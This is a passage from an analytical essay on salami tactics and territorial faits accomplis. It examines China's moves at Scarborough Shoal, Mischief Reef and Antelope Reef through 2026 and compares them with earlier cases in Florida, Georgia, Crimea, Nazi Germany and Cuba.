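A count of land grabs misses steps that take no land. For his dissertation, Altman studied the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 most closely. He argues that in both crises, the two sides looked for ways to advance without firing on each other. Most of their moves would not count as land grabs, because neither side was trying to seize the other's territory. A patrol that stops foreign fishermen from using a reef would not count either, even if it did so every day for years.

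Successful seizures that drew little attention may also be missing from the record. Researchers usually find cases through diplomatic protests, news reports and earlier lists of conflicts, all of which depend on someone having protested or reported the seizure. If a state moves a border post a few hundred metres across an empty plateau and its neighbour ignores it, researchers may find very little evidence. The record would then make seizures look more violent and less successful than they are.

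The earlier lists are also flawed. Altman looked for cases using data from the Correlates of War project, a standard source on conflicts since 1816. Researchers at the University of Alabama who spent about ten years correcting the project's data up to 1992 report "numerous, sometimes egregious, errors". Altman checked and coded his cases himself, so the lists' mistakes about known incidents should affect his results less than the incidents they omit.

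These datasets treat each seizure separately, which is the larger difficulty for a study of salami tactics. A series of four land grabs by one state against the same neighbour adds four to the total, as would four unconnected seizures. Sorting Altman's cases by challenger and defender would be a start, but it would also pick up the 28 immediate attempts at recapture, in which the original defender is listed as the state seizing land.

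Some datasets do record repeated moves. In *North Korea's Militarized Provocations, 1995-2016*, Anderson lists 140 incidents involving a single challenger, more than six a year. They include incursions by land, sea and air, exchanges of fire, and missile and nuclear tests. The list is much closer to the long record of limited attacks that Van Jackson had in mind when he used North Korea as an example of gradual faits accomplis. However, Anderson counts provocations, most of which did not leave North Korea holding anything new. A missile test, for example, takes no territory, though it may change what other governments fear.

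A newer pair of datasets, by the political scientists Douglas Gibler and Steve Miller, might help. One lists individual militarized events and the other groups these events into larger confrontations, according to *The Data*, an online guide to conflict datasets. A researcher could therefore follow the moves within a confrontation one by one. But a patient challenger leaves long gaps between steps, and if a confrontation ends when the shooting or the threats stop, a slow series will be spread across several confrontations.

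The central claim about salami tactics is that letting one step pass makes another more likely. With a suitable dataset, one could test this by comparing how often a second seizure followed when defenders of similar strength accepted the first and when they resisted. A comparison that ignored strength could mislead, because weak states are more likely to accept a loss and are also tempting targets however they responded before. One could also look at cases where something unrelated to the dispute, such as an election or an earthquake, kept a government from responding to the first seizure.

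## What has happened in the South China Sea?

Most of what China has done in the South China Sea since 1995 would not show up in a count of land grabs, because China has built mainly on reefs it already held and uses ships to control other places without seizing land. Yet the case comes up often in discussions of salami tactics. It is still going on, so nobody knows how the latest steps will end.

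China claims nearly the whole sea, including two scattered groups of islands and reefs, the Paracels in the north-west and the Spratlys further south. Taiwan makes much the same claims. Vietnam claims both groups in full, the Philippines claims part of the Spratlys, and Malaysia and Brunei have smaller claims in the south. China and the Philippines also dispute Scarborough Shoal, a triangle of reefs around a lagoon about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island.

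In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention gives each coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, in which it alone has the right to the fish and the seabed resources. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to resources across most of the sea had no legal basis. It found that Mischief Reef, a Spratly reef on which China had built an artificial island, lay in the Philippine zone, and that China had wrongly kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. The tribunal did not decide who owned any of the islands, and the case did not concern the Paracels. The tribunal had no means of enforcing its ruling. According to ABC News' *Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on disputed South China Sea shoal* (2026), China refused to take part in the case and dismissed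 the ruling as a sham concocted by the United States and the Philippines.

### From fishermen's shelters to missiles

Early in 1995 the Philippines discovered that Chinese forces had built small huts on stilts at the previously unoccupied Mischief Reef. China described them as shelters for fishermen. The Philippines protested strongly, but its navy was weak and American forces had left their Philippine bases in 1992. China kept the huts and within a few years replaced them with concrete buildings.

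In 1999 the Philippines carried out a fait accompli of its own. It deliberately ran an old navy ship, the BRP *Sierra Madre*, aground at Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and has kept sailors on board ever since. China also claims the shoal and wants the ship towed away.

The next major step came at Scarborough Shoal in April 2012, when Filipino sailors tried to arrest Chinese fishermen and Chinese government ships blocked them. China said its ships were protecting the fishermen. The Philippine ships left after a stand-off of about two months. American officials thought they had arranged for both sides to withdraw, but China denied agreeing to this. Chinese ships have controlled the shoal ever since, and its loss prompted the Philippines to go to arbitration.

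Between 2013 and 2017 China turned seven Spratly reefs, including Mischief Reef, into artificial islands. Three of them have runways long enough for military aircraft, including a 3 km runway built on Fiery Cross Reef in 2015. China emphasised the islands' use for weather forecasting, navigation and rescue at sea, but its foreign ministry also acknowledged in April 2015 that they would serve defence. That September, President Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise them.

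China then armed the islands. WBUR's *In South China Sea Islands, Anti-Aircraft And Radar Systems Emerge* reported that a monitoring group expected Mischief Reef to get large anti-aircraft guns and a defence against cruise missiles. China's defence ministry justified such weapons by comparing China to a householder who readies a slingshot when someone makes threats at the front door. Missiles now protect the islands. In 2018 Admiral Philip Davidson, soon to command American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China could control the South China Sea in any situation short of war with the United States.

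Mischief Reef went from huts to an armed island in a little over twenty years. An innocent purpose could explain each stage, and by the time that explanation became hard to believe, China had a large garrison on the reef.

### Why did nobody stop the building?

The United States has repeatedly warned that it must defend the Philippines if Philippine forces, ships or aircraft come under armed attack, but China already occupied the seven reefs and could enlarge them by dredging, without attacking anyone. The United States also took no position on who owned the reefs, so it could not treat the work as an invasion of an ally's territory.

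In a speech in Singapore in May 2015, the US defence secretary, Ash Carter, called for a lasting halt to land reclamation by every claimant and said that the disputes had no military solution. He argued that building an airfield on an underwater rock gave nobody sovereign rights, and said that American forces would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allowed. He thus defined the American interest as freedom of navigation, which the navy could uphold by sailing past the new islands without removing them. Carter was stating public policy, and officials may have had further, undisclosed reasons for it, such as the risk of a clash with a nuclear power.

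Reversing China's island-building would have been much harder than preventing it. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, the nominee for secretary of state, told senators that the United States should deny China access to the islands. Keeping Chinese ships from reaching the garrisons there would have meant a blockade, which the new administration never attempted.

The other claimants were in an even weaker position. The Philippines was relying on the arbitration, but the tribunal took three and a half years to rule, and China had done most of the dredging by then. Vietnam had been enlarging its own islands, so it could hardly argue that reclamation was wrong in itself. None of them had a coast guard that could block China's dredgers for long, and the first to use its navy would have risked being blamed for a war.

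### The platform at Scarborough Shoal

China has never built an island at Scarborough Shoal. In September 2025 it declared a nature reserve there, and the Philippines protested. China installed two buoys in October. On 25 May 2026 the Philippines found a six-by-six-metre floating platform in the lagoon. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) states that no such structure had appeared at the shoal before.

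The Philippines lodged a protest, and on 9 June officials said publicly that there were people on the platform. They feared it was the beginning of an island base. According to ABC News, General Romeo Brawner, head of the Philippine armed forces, recalled that China had once turned a small structure into an artificial island, and said the military would not let this happen again. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that scientific research at the shoal was among "the legitimate rights of a sovereign state". *‘Not a single inch’* (Robles, 2026) cited observers who suspected an "old playbook" in which scientific work prepares the way for a military presence.

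China removed the platform on 17 June, 23 days after its discovery. Philippine pressure may have worked, or China may have planned all along to remove the platform. Chinese officials had described it as a temporary research facility, and it had appeared as a Chinese survey ship, the *Xiang Yang Hong 33*, was finishing several days of work at the shoal. The timing fits both explanations. Either way, China gave up little, because the two buoys and several other objects that the Philippine coast guard had spotted in May remained. China had also been able to see how the Philippines reacted to a structure in the lagoon.

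Brawner was worried about later steps. The platform had almost no immediate value, since it took up 36 square metres of a lagoon that China already controlled, but Mischief Reef gave the Philippines a strong reason to fear what might follow.

### Five ships a day

The larger change was in the number of ships, although the platform got more attention. Sato counted the China Coast Guard's "ship-days" at Scarborough (one ship present for one day) using the position signals that vessels broadcast. Dividing her totals by the number of days gives the average number of ships there at a time.

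| Period | China Coast Guard ship-days | Average ships present |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

In May 2026, when the platform appeared, an average of about seven Chinese coast guard ships patrolled a perimeter roughly 30 nautical miles from the shoal, covering every approach to it. Six to eight maritime militia vessels kept watch closer to the shoal. Sato reports that the Chinese coast guard has not had a presence like this anywhere in the South China Sea since regular tracking began in 2019.

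The counts are probably too low, since crews can switch their transponders off. Satellite images of an encounter on 27 May showed ships that did not appear in the transponder data. Part of the increase could come from crews broadcasting more consistently, though that is unlikely to explain a presence that has more than tripled in two years.

Philippine government ships also increased their patrols, from 30 ship-days a month in the first half of 2025 to 43 a year later. Chinese patrols rose from 90 to 156 ship-days a month over the same period, so the gap widened despite the Philippine increase. Sato counted interactions between the two sides' ships on 112 of the 181 days.

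A fait accompli that depends on patrols lasts only as long as the ships stay. If China withdrew its ships from Scarborough, Filipino fishermen could return to the lagoon. China therefore has to keep patrolling to hold its position there, whereas its artificial island at Mischief Reef would remain even without patrols. But a nearby artificial island makes patrols cheaper, since crews far from the mainland need somewhere to dock and resupply. In Maass's terms, one step can lower the challenger's cost, c, of later steps. His model omits this effect because it treats c as fixed.

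So far China has increased its control of Scarborough Shoal without reclaiming land or building anything permanent there, the two steps Sato calls the traditional red lines. A red line is a declared limit that is supposed to bring a response if crossed. China has held the surrounding waters for fourteen years and has the dredgers to build an island, but has not done so. The prospect of an American response may have deterred it, or it may see little need for an island while its ships can keep others out.

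### A wooden baton and water cannon

In the summer of 2026 the confrontations became more violent. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes a stand-off in June, as a joint exercise involving the Philippines, the United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand was ending. Navies rarely face each other directly there, because both governments usually send coast guard ships, which look less like the start of a war.

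The most serious injury reported that July came from a clash at Second Thomas Shoal on 20 July. Eight people in a Chinese coast guard boat approached the *Sierra Madre*, circled it at close range and took pictures. Filipino sailors in two rubber boats asked them to back away. The Philippine military said the Chinese then repeatedly hit one sailor on the head with a wooden baton and damaged his boat (ABC News, *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor*, 2026). Other sailors filmed it. China said the Philippines had provoked the incident (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China, Philippines Trade Accusations over South China Sea Encounter*, 2026). The next day it summoned the Philippine ambassador over what it called a "malicious" attack on its coastguards (Chen, *China lodges protest with Philippines after latest Second Thomas Shoal clash*, 2026).

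The clash shows how the choice of weapon can keep violence below a threshold, though it was not a fait accompli, because no territory changed hands. If the Chinese crew had shot the man, a member of the Philippine navy, Washington would have found it very hard to deny that an armed attack had taken place, whereas the use of a baton left much more room for doubt. Philippine officials also praised their sailors for doing nothing that could have escalated the clash.

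On 23 July another confrontation began at Scarborough Shoal. *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes* (Wang, 2026) reports that ten Philippine and fifteen Chinese vessels were facing each other by the next morning. A China Coast Guard spokesman confirmed that it had used water cannon and blocked the Philippine ships. The coast guard said the ships had been acting illegally in waters under Chinese jurisdiction and that it had taken "control measures in accordance with the law". On 30 July China's military and coast guard both patrolled near the shoal, according to *China's military, coast guard, patrol contested shoal in South China Sea* (AsiaOne, 2026).

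### A new island at Antelope Reef

While the Philippines was worrying about a platform, China was building an island of nearly six square kilometres at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. The reef, previously one of China's smallest outposts in the group, lies about 160 nautical miles from the Chinese naval base at Sanya, on Hainan Island, and 216 from Da Nang in Vietnam. China has held all the Paracels since 1974, when it drove out South Vietnamese forces in a brief battle. It had 20 outposts there, according to Defense News' *China appears set on militarizing another reef in the South China Sea* (2026).

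China began major dredging at Antelope in October 2025, a month after declaring the nature reserve at Scarborough. It was China's first significant island-building since 2017. The open-source analyst Damien Symon noticed signs of the work in December and publicized it in early January. By March 2026 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington think tank project that tracks such work by satellite, had measured about 1,490 acres of new land. That was close to the 1,504 acres of Mischief Reef, which had been China's largest island in the sea.

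Vietnam declared that any foreign activity on the reef without its permission was "completely illegal and invalid". China's foreign ministry replied that the Paracels were indisputably Chinese and that the work was "necessary construction on our own territory" to improve living conditions and the local economy, according to Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam protests China’s development of disputed reef in South China Sea* (2026). In June the Chinese scholar Ding Duo called the work "modest" in the official China Daily and said it was meant to make the waters safer for everyone. AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026), which quotes him, notes that China had given similar reasons for its work in the Spratly islands.

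The dredgers had left by summer. Images from July showed an island nearly 6 km long with a deep harbour, a 680-metre wharf and a coast guard ship alongside. In August the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef?* put the finished landmass at 1,458 acres, slightly less than in March. Workers had started digging a strip 180 feet wide, the same width as China's runways elsewhere in the sea. It was 4,300 feet long, with room to extend it to about 10,000. Next to it they were digging foundations that matched the large hangars at China's other airstrips.

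By late September 2026, Chinese crews were levelling the ground on Antelope Reef and compacting it with cranes. Ben Lewis, who runs a platform that tracks the Chinese military, expected a paved runway in the first half of 2027 and a first landing by the middle of that year. He based this estimate on China's earlier construction at Fiery Cross, and said China had had ten years "to get faster at this". He had not yet seen digging for the fuel and ammunition stores that a large base would need, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026). In November, CNA's *Beijing bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* (2026) put the runway's length at nearly 3 km.

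China had still not acknowledged a military base by October, and state media said the island would be used for weather forecasting and research. The runway, the hangars and the example of the Spratlys together make a purely civilian explanation hard to believe, although civilian aircraft can also use a long runway. The most revealing parts of a base also come late in construction. An April article from the Lowy Institute observed that docks and engineering works come before airstrips and missile systems, so a defender who waited for missiles before objecting would be objecting to a finished base.

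Building may be spreading to the neighbouring islets. In August, AsiaOne's *New installations emerge on islet as China accelerates South China Sea build-up* (2026) reported a three-pronged construction on Yagong Island, near Antelope Reef, though analysts could not yet tell what it was for.

### How can a step of 1,458 acres be limited?

Antelope is about 160,000 times the size of the platform at Scarborough. *China’s Massive New Artificial Island In The South China Sea Emerges* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) notes that it went from a reef to an island within a year. A step is limited in Maass's sense if the challenger can expect it not to bring major retaliation, so a large step can still count as a salami tactic. By that measure, Antelope may have been a safer step than the platform.

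China already held the reef, and no outside power had promised to get it back. The American treaty protects the Philippines, which does not claim the Paracels. Vietnam does claim them, but it has no such alliance and would have had to attack a Chinese garrison close to China's main southern naval base, with little hope of success. In Maass's model, if the chance of reversing a step is one in a hundred, retaliation makes sense only if the defender expects to lose more than a hundred times as much from the step as from the fight. No plausible island is worth that much, so making the island larger hardly changes whether retaliation makes sense.

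At Scarborough Shoal, by contrast, the Philippines, a United States ally, has a claim and still sends ships, and a first permanent building would cross a line everyone can recognise. Even a small building there could be more dangerous than an enormous island at Antelope Reef. The threshold depends at least as much on who already holds the place and what others have committed to defend as on the size of the step.

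The comparison is imperfect because the Philippines publicises Chinese actions as a matter of policy, while Vietnam tends to protest more quietly. The difference in publicity may therefore exaggerate the difference in danger. Vietnam also had less to fear from further steps, since it lost the last of the Paracels half a century ago, whereas the Philippines could still lose its remaining access to Scarborough and its outposts in the Spratlys.

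In 2002 China and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a declaration that set a landmark of the sort Schelling described, the easily seen line between an empty reef and an occupied one. They agreed not to inhabit features that were then uninhabited, but the declaration did not clearly forbid a government to enlarge an outpost it already had. That left room for thousands of acres of construction. China's seven Spratly islands, Antelope and Vietnam's expanded islands all stand on features that the builder already occupied.

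One could object that Antelope is not a step, because China took nothing in 2025 that it did not have in 1974. The 1974 seizure was not a clean fait accompli either, because it involved a battle. On this view, China is strengthening an old conquest, and calling this "salami tactics" adds nothing.

That seems right about the land but not about the sea around it. Antelope's lagoon could shelter many more coast guard and militia vessels than the harbours nearby, and aircraft and sensors based there could cover more of the water off Vietnam. According to AsiaOne, the security scholar Collin Koh thinks the base could help China protect its missile submarines and complicate American and Vietnamese submarine operations. These changes would improve China's position without the consent of the states that lose by them. The gains may be fairly small, however. In March the Asia Maritime Transparency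 Initiative called the likely gains in capability "incremental, rather than monumental", since China already has a large base at Woody Island in the same group. The Straits Times described a completed Antelope as China's most significant military expansion in the sea for a decade, which is consistent with a small gain if no other expansion in that decade was very large.

Rights at sea depend on a feature's natural condition, so China cannot turn a reef into a legal island by pouring sand on it. Building there still gives China a place to keep ships, aircraft and people, however a court might rule on its title to the reef.

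Scarborough fits the definition better. The rivalry is obvious, each change has been limited, and the reserve, buoys, platform and patrols all point towards exclusive control. It is doubtful whether this is a fait accompli, since the platform has gone and the patrols could stop. The label will fit better if the buoys and the nature reserve become part of everyday administration, with Chinese officials deciding who may enter.

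### China's account and Vietnam's islands

Chinese officials say that China has sovereignty over the islands, that building and policing there are lawful, and that the Philippines causes the clashes by sending ships into Chinese waters. After the protest over the platform, China's foreign ministry told Manila to "cease maritime infringements and provocations". On this account, China is the defender, and the Philippines is attempting a fait accompli when it patrols near Scarborough or keeps a grounded navy ship on Second Thomas Shoal.

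The 2016 arbitral award is strong evidence against part of this. The tribunal found that China had no right to shut Filipino fishermen out of Scarborough Shoal, whoever owns the rocks there, and no right to build on Mischief Reef. The award is weaker evidence about the Paracels, which the tribunal did not consider.

The claim that China is reacting to the Philippines is harder to test, because monthly totals don't show which country moved first. Philippine patrols at Scarborough did increase in 2026. But between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, China added 66 ship-days a month, about five times the 13 that the Philippines added. This suggests that China was doing more than matching Philippine increases.

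China has a stronger argument about the Spratlys, where it arrived late. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Taiwan all had outposts there before China occupied its first reefs in 1988. Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at one of those reefs that year. Mischief Reef was unoccupied in 1995, but other governments had earlier taken unoccupied reefs without anyone's consent.

Vietnam has continued to build in the Spratlys. By the spring of 2026 it had created about 2,771 acres of artificial land there, 534 of them in the previous year, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative. It had 15 harbours, 11 of them new since 2021. Vietnam had been catching up with China, whose total was about 5,460 acres, or about 4,000 without Antelope Reef.

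The same analysis concludes that Vietnam's building is likely to do more than China's to change how forces operate in the South China Sea, unless China adds to its other islands or puts radically different equipment on Antelope. Vietnam's new harbours are spread through an island group where it previously had much less capacity, while Antelope adds to a part of the sea where China was already strong. This is a forecast, because Vietnam still has to finish its facilities and station forces at them.

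Anyone who calls Antelope a slice therefore has to explain why Barque Canada Reef, Vietnam's largest base, is not one. China claims that reef, Vietnam enlarged it without China's consent, and China has not used force to stop the work. One possible answer is that China uses its islands to support fleets that drive other countries' fishermen and patrols out of disputed waters, while Vietnam has not used its islands this way on a comparable scale. This is a real difference, but it concerns how each government uses its islands, which satellite images of the construction would not show.

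Vietnam's success also shows that the stronger side can face the defender's problem. China could easily destroy a half-built Vietnamese harbour, but it would have to start a fight with a neighbour over a few acres that Vietnam already occupied. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative suggested that China may have intended Antelope partly as a message to Vietnam. If so, China responded to Vietnam's series of small steps by taking a large one where it was unlikely to meet resistance.

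### One plan, or thirty years of opportunities?

Listing these events in order makes them look like a single design, an impression that Mazower questioned in histories of Eastern Europe. In *PRC Assertiveness in the South China Sea* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Chubb catalogued China's moves in the dispute from 1970 to 2015 and found that it took steps to strengthen its position in most of those years. He places the most important change in 2007, when China began to use coercion against other claimants regularly. That was before the global financial crisis and five years before Xi Jinping took power, the events people often treat as the turning point.

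Chubb's findings suggest that China has long wanted control of the South China Sea and changed its methods once it had the ships and agencies to enforce its claims. This fits Maass's definition of salami tactics, which allows for opportunism, even if no official in 1995 foresaw a runway on Mischief Reef. China's long-standing ambition does not mean that each new object at sea is the start of an island, since the data also include declarations and patrols that led to no construction.

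Mischief Reef is still the most relevant precedent for the Philippines in deciding how to treat a platform or a buoy at Scarborough. It is the only such precedent, as China does not appear to have put buildings on any other empty Spratly reef since 1995. China's position at Scarborough is in one respect more advanced than it was at Mischief when the first huts went up, because Chinese ships already control the surrounding water.

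## When has slicing worked elsewhere, and when has it failed?

China's series in the South China Sea is unfinished, but some older series have ended, or at least gone far enough to compare.

| Case | Steps | Pretext | What resisting meant | Could the defender reverse a step? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1810–1819 | Baton Rouge, Mobile, Amelia Island, the Spanish forts | Disorder and self-defence | War while Spain's empire was collapsing | Only with troops it could not spare | Spain ceded the whole territory |
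| Georgia since 2008 | Occupation, recognition, fences, treaties | Protecting residents, following old maps | War with a nuclear power | It could pull up a sign but not expel an army | Still going on in 2026 |
| Crimea, 2014 | Disguised troops, a referendum, annexation | Protecting Russians | War with a nuclear power | Not without heavy losses | Sanctions, then a far larger war from 2022 |
| Germany, 1936–1939 | Rhineland, Austria, Sudetenland, Prague | Equal rights, self-determination | A European war before rearmament was complete | Perhaps in 1936, with more difficulty later | Britain and France went to war over Poland |
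| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet arms, air defences, nuclear missiles | Defending Cuba | A risk of nuclear war | Yes, while the missiles were still being installed | The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for concessions |

### Florida and a collapsing empire

In 1810 President Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to West Florida with instructions to tell its people that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Madison also had the governor of neighbouring Mississippi prepare militia in case of "internal convulsions". Spain's hold was so weak that its governor of West Florida offered that year to hand the territory to the United States unless help reached him at once. *Salami Tactics* recounts that Congress approved and Madison sent agents to accept, but the Spanish governor received help from Havana and Mexico.

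The next step was small mainly because of American politics. During the War of 1812 a group of Southerners wanted to seize all of Florida, although the war was against Britain. The Senate narrowly rejected this, and the surviving bill authorized only the capture of Mobile.

One step, the seizure of Amelia Island, failed at first. American troops moved in behind the "Patriots" who took the island in 1812, but withdrew the following year. In 1817 the United States had a much better pretext, removing pirates, because Gregor MacGregor's adventurers and then a French corsair, Louis-Michel Aury, had used the island as a base. John Quincy Adams argued in the cabinet that expelling them would show that the United States could keep order where Spain could not. President Monroe sent troops that December and declared Spanish authority there "completely extinct".

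Jackson's campaign of 1818 was the largest step, yet the United States lost little by it. The Spanish garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight. Jackson also ordered the capture of St. Augustine, but Monroe countermanded the order. Monroe agreed to give the forts back, but by then everyone knew how easily they fell. In December Adams threatened to recognize the rebel republics of Latin America, which Spain feared more than losing Florida. Spain could have retaken a fort or two, but at the risk of a war that would have ended its empire elsewhere.

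### Georgia's moving fences

Russia's series in Georgia began with a large step, the war of August 2008. South Ossetia and Abkhazia had been outside Georgian control since the Soviet Union broke up. On the night of 7 August, after attacks by South Ossetian separatists, Georgia shelled the regional capital, Tskhinvali. Russia invaded and drove Georgian forces out of both regions within five days. An inquiry for the European Union found that the Georgian barrage sparked the war but also blamed Russia for provoking and escalating it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Georgia started it* (2009). Georgia said that it was responding to a Russian invasion already under way, but the inquiry did not consider this claim sufficiently substantiated, Civil.ge reported.

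Georgia fired first, which gave Russia the pretext of protecting its peacekeepers and the many residents it had given passports. It also gave other governments a reason to stay out. The United States only sent humanitarian aid and flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that the United States had worked for 45 years to avoid a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change course.

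The later steps look much more like slices. Russia recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states on 26 August 2008 and stationed up to 3,800 soldiers in each. From 2009 its border guards began to turn the lines around them into a physical barrier, a process known as "borderisation". By March 2018 fences covered at least 52 of the 350 kilometres around South Ossetia and about 49 of the 145 around Abkhazia, according to Georgian figures cited in the European Court of Human Rights' *Georgia v. Russia (IV)* (2024). In 2013 Russian soldiers told Davit Vanishvili, then 85, that the line ran through his village. He could stay in his house on the far side of the wire or leave it for good. He stayed, and relatives passed his pension and medicine through the fence after dark.

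Michigan Public (2017) reported that some farmers went to bed thinking their orchards were in Georgia and woke to find fences and trenches across them. Other moves came with a warning. According to a Russian sign in the village of Dvani, the wire would soon move further into Georgian-held land, and one farmer had been told it would advance 50 metres and take his son's house.

The line was easy to move because nobody had agreed where it was. The 2008 ceasefire did not specify it, and the two sides used different maps, according to Civil.ge. IWPR, a group that trains and publishes local journalists, reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Karasin, said the South Ossetians were only marking their true boundary from Soviet-era maps. An agreed line might have protected the farmers, but Georgia refused to discuss one, presumably because that would have implied that it accepted a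 border there.

In July 2015 Russian troops moved the boundary markers 450 metres deeper into Georgia, as Rettman (2015) reported. This brought them close to the country's main highway and put 1,605 metres of an oil pipeline beyond Georgia's control. Russia's foreign ministry denied that the line had moved, according to Reuters. RFE/RL's *Russian Troops Demarcate Part Of Georgian Oil Pipeline* shows protesters pulling up one of the new signs in the village of Khurvaleti. Removing the Russian border guards would have been much harder, and no Georgian government was going to restart the 2008 war over 450 metres.

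Georgia did have a low-risk way to retaliate, which was to sue. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay damages for more than 29,000 people harmed by the barriers (*Russia must pay Georgia over 253 million euros*, 2025). Russia had left the human rights convention in 2022 and took no part in the proceedings, so the award probably did little to deter it.

The line has been calmer since 2022. The International Crisis Group's *Fenced In* attributes this partly to Russia's preoccupation with Ukraine and partly to Georgia's caution, including its refusal to join sanctions. In September 2026, international mediators welcomed the more frequent opening of crossing points, according to the EUMM's *134th Incident Prevention and Response Mechanism meeting takes place in Ergneti* (2026).

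Russia has changed the kind of step it takes. On 9 May 2026 President Putin and South Ossetia's leader, Alan Gagloev, signed a treaty that for the first time let Russian citizens hold office there (Castillo, 2026, *Some Georgians Think Russia Just Annexed Part of Their Country*). Gagloev resigned in June to become an adviser to Putin. His successor, Marat Kambolov, a Russian official with no earlier ties to the region, won a vote on 18 September with 85 per cent, according to The Messenger's *Kambolov Declared Winner of Tskhinvali 'Presidential Vote,' West Condemns Process* (2026). The European Union called these steps moves towards illegal annexation. They gave Russia no land it did not already control, and it is hard to see how Georgia could have met any of them with force.

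### Crimea, and the end of small steps in Ukraine

Russia took Crimea in about three weeks. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints between the peninsula and the mainland and seized the parliament, the airports and Ukrainian bases. Putin said they were local "self-defense groups" who might have bought their uniforms in shops. Protesters had just driven out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, and the new government told its forces in Crimea not to resist, fearing that Russia would use a fight as an excuse to go further. Russia then held a referendum that offered no option of keeping the status quo, and annexed the peninsula in March.

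Military retaliation for Russia's seizure of Crimea was never likely, and President Obama said, "We don't need a war." The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions instead, and by the end of 2015 the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put their cost at more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin expected something milder, because oil stayed at around $100 a barrel until August 2014 and its later fall in price made the sanctions hurt more. In return Putin got secure control of the naval base at Sevastopol, a halt to Ukraine's progress towards NATO, and a rise of about 20 points in his approval rating.

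Russia's next step after taking Crimea met more resistance. When Russian-backed fighters seized towns in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in April 2014, Ukraine sent its army, and by August it had retaken so much ground that Russia had to send in regular troops to save the separatists. The loss of Crimea had made it much harder for Ukrainians to believe that restraint would satisfy Russia.

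By the start of 2022 Russia and its proxies held about 7 per cent of Ukraine, most of it since 2014. These seizures had made the rest of the country harder to win over. Crimea and the occupied east had supplied many of the votes for parties friendly to Russia, and those voters no longer took part in Ukrainian elections. Seizing a few more towns in the east would not have given Putin a friendly government in Kyiv.

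On 24 February 2022 Putin gave up small steps and invaded Ukraine from several directions, sending one force straight at Kyiv. That force was far too small to take a defended city of almost three million people, which suggests that he expected the government to collapse. The government did not collapse, and the Russians left the area around the capital within six weeks. Western governments sent Ukraine arms on a scale they had refused in 2014, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The war was still going on when Castillo wrote in June 2026.

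The 2022 invasion was an attempted conquest, so it is weak evidence about whether another small step would have worked. But it suggests that success can mislead a challenger. In 2014, Ukrainian soldiers in Crimea stood aside on orders from a government that was only a few days old. Those circumstances were very unusual, so the soldiers' response was a poor guide to how Ukrainians would behave in 2022.

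### Germany and the step that gave it away

Hitler's first large fait accompli took place on German soil. The treaties of Versailles and Locarno barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. On 7 March 1936 he sent them in. In a speech that day, he cited a new pact between France and the Soviet Union as justification and offered his neighbours non-aggression pacts. Only three battalions went west of the Rhine. French generals greatly overestimated the German force and told their government that expelling it would require general mobilization, weeks before an election. Hitler later said that a French advance would have forced him into a humiliating retreat, though historians disagree about the extent to which his troops had orders to withdraw.

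Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938, again by marching in. He then demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia, under threat of force, and Britain and France agreed at Munich in September. Four days before the agreement, he had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. The two gains added some ten million people to Germany without a war.

Many people in Britain accepted an innocent explanation for each of these moves, that Germans were joining other Germans or garrisoning their own towns. On 15 March 1939 German troops entered Prague and took over the Czech lands, whose people were mostly not German, so a limited aim could no longer explain what Hitler was doing. This would be the revealing step in the Bayesian example. British policy changed within days, and on 31 March the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, promised to defend Poland.

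Britain and France lost a good deal by waiting. Czechoslovakia had more than thirty divisions and strong border fortifications, and German forces later used Czech tanks against France. But Britain also built up its fighter squadrons and a chain of radar stations during the delay, and historians still argue over which side gained more from it.

Hitler seems to have thought that the British promise was a bluff, especially after he signed a pact with the Soviet Union in August. He told his generals that the enemies he had seen at Munich were "little worms". He invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. His step-by-step approach had worked extremely well until then, but it failed when it led to a war with Britain that he had hoped to avoid or postpone. Its earlier success is part of the reason he misjudged the last step.

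### Cuba was less gradual than it looked

Schelling thought the Soviet Union had tried salami tactics in Cuba "for a long time". Soviet arms shipments to the island did look like a series of steps from Washington. Rifles and tanks came first, then jet fighters, then anti-aircraft missiles in the summer of 1962, and the Americans put up with all of them. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed sites for nuclear missiles that could reach the United States.

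Soviet records that became available in the 1990s show instead that the deployment was a single large fait accompli. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used these records to trace the missiles to a decision that Nikita Khrushchev put to his colleagues in May 1962. The summer's shipments were largely one secret operation involving more than 40,000 troops, and the anti-aircraft missiles were there partly to protect the nuclear ones. Khrushchev meant to announce the finished deployment in November, after the American elections, but the Americans discovered it before it was complete.

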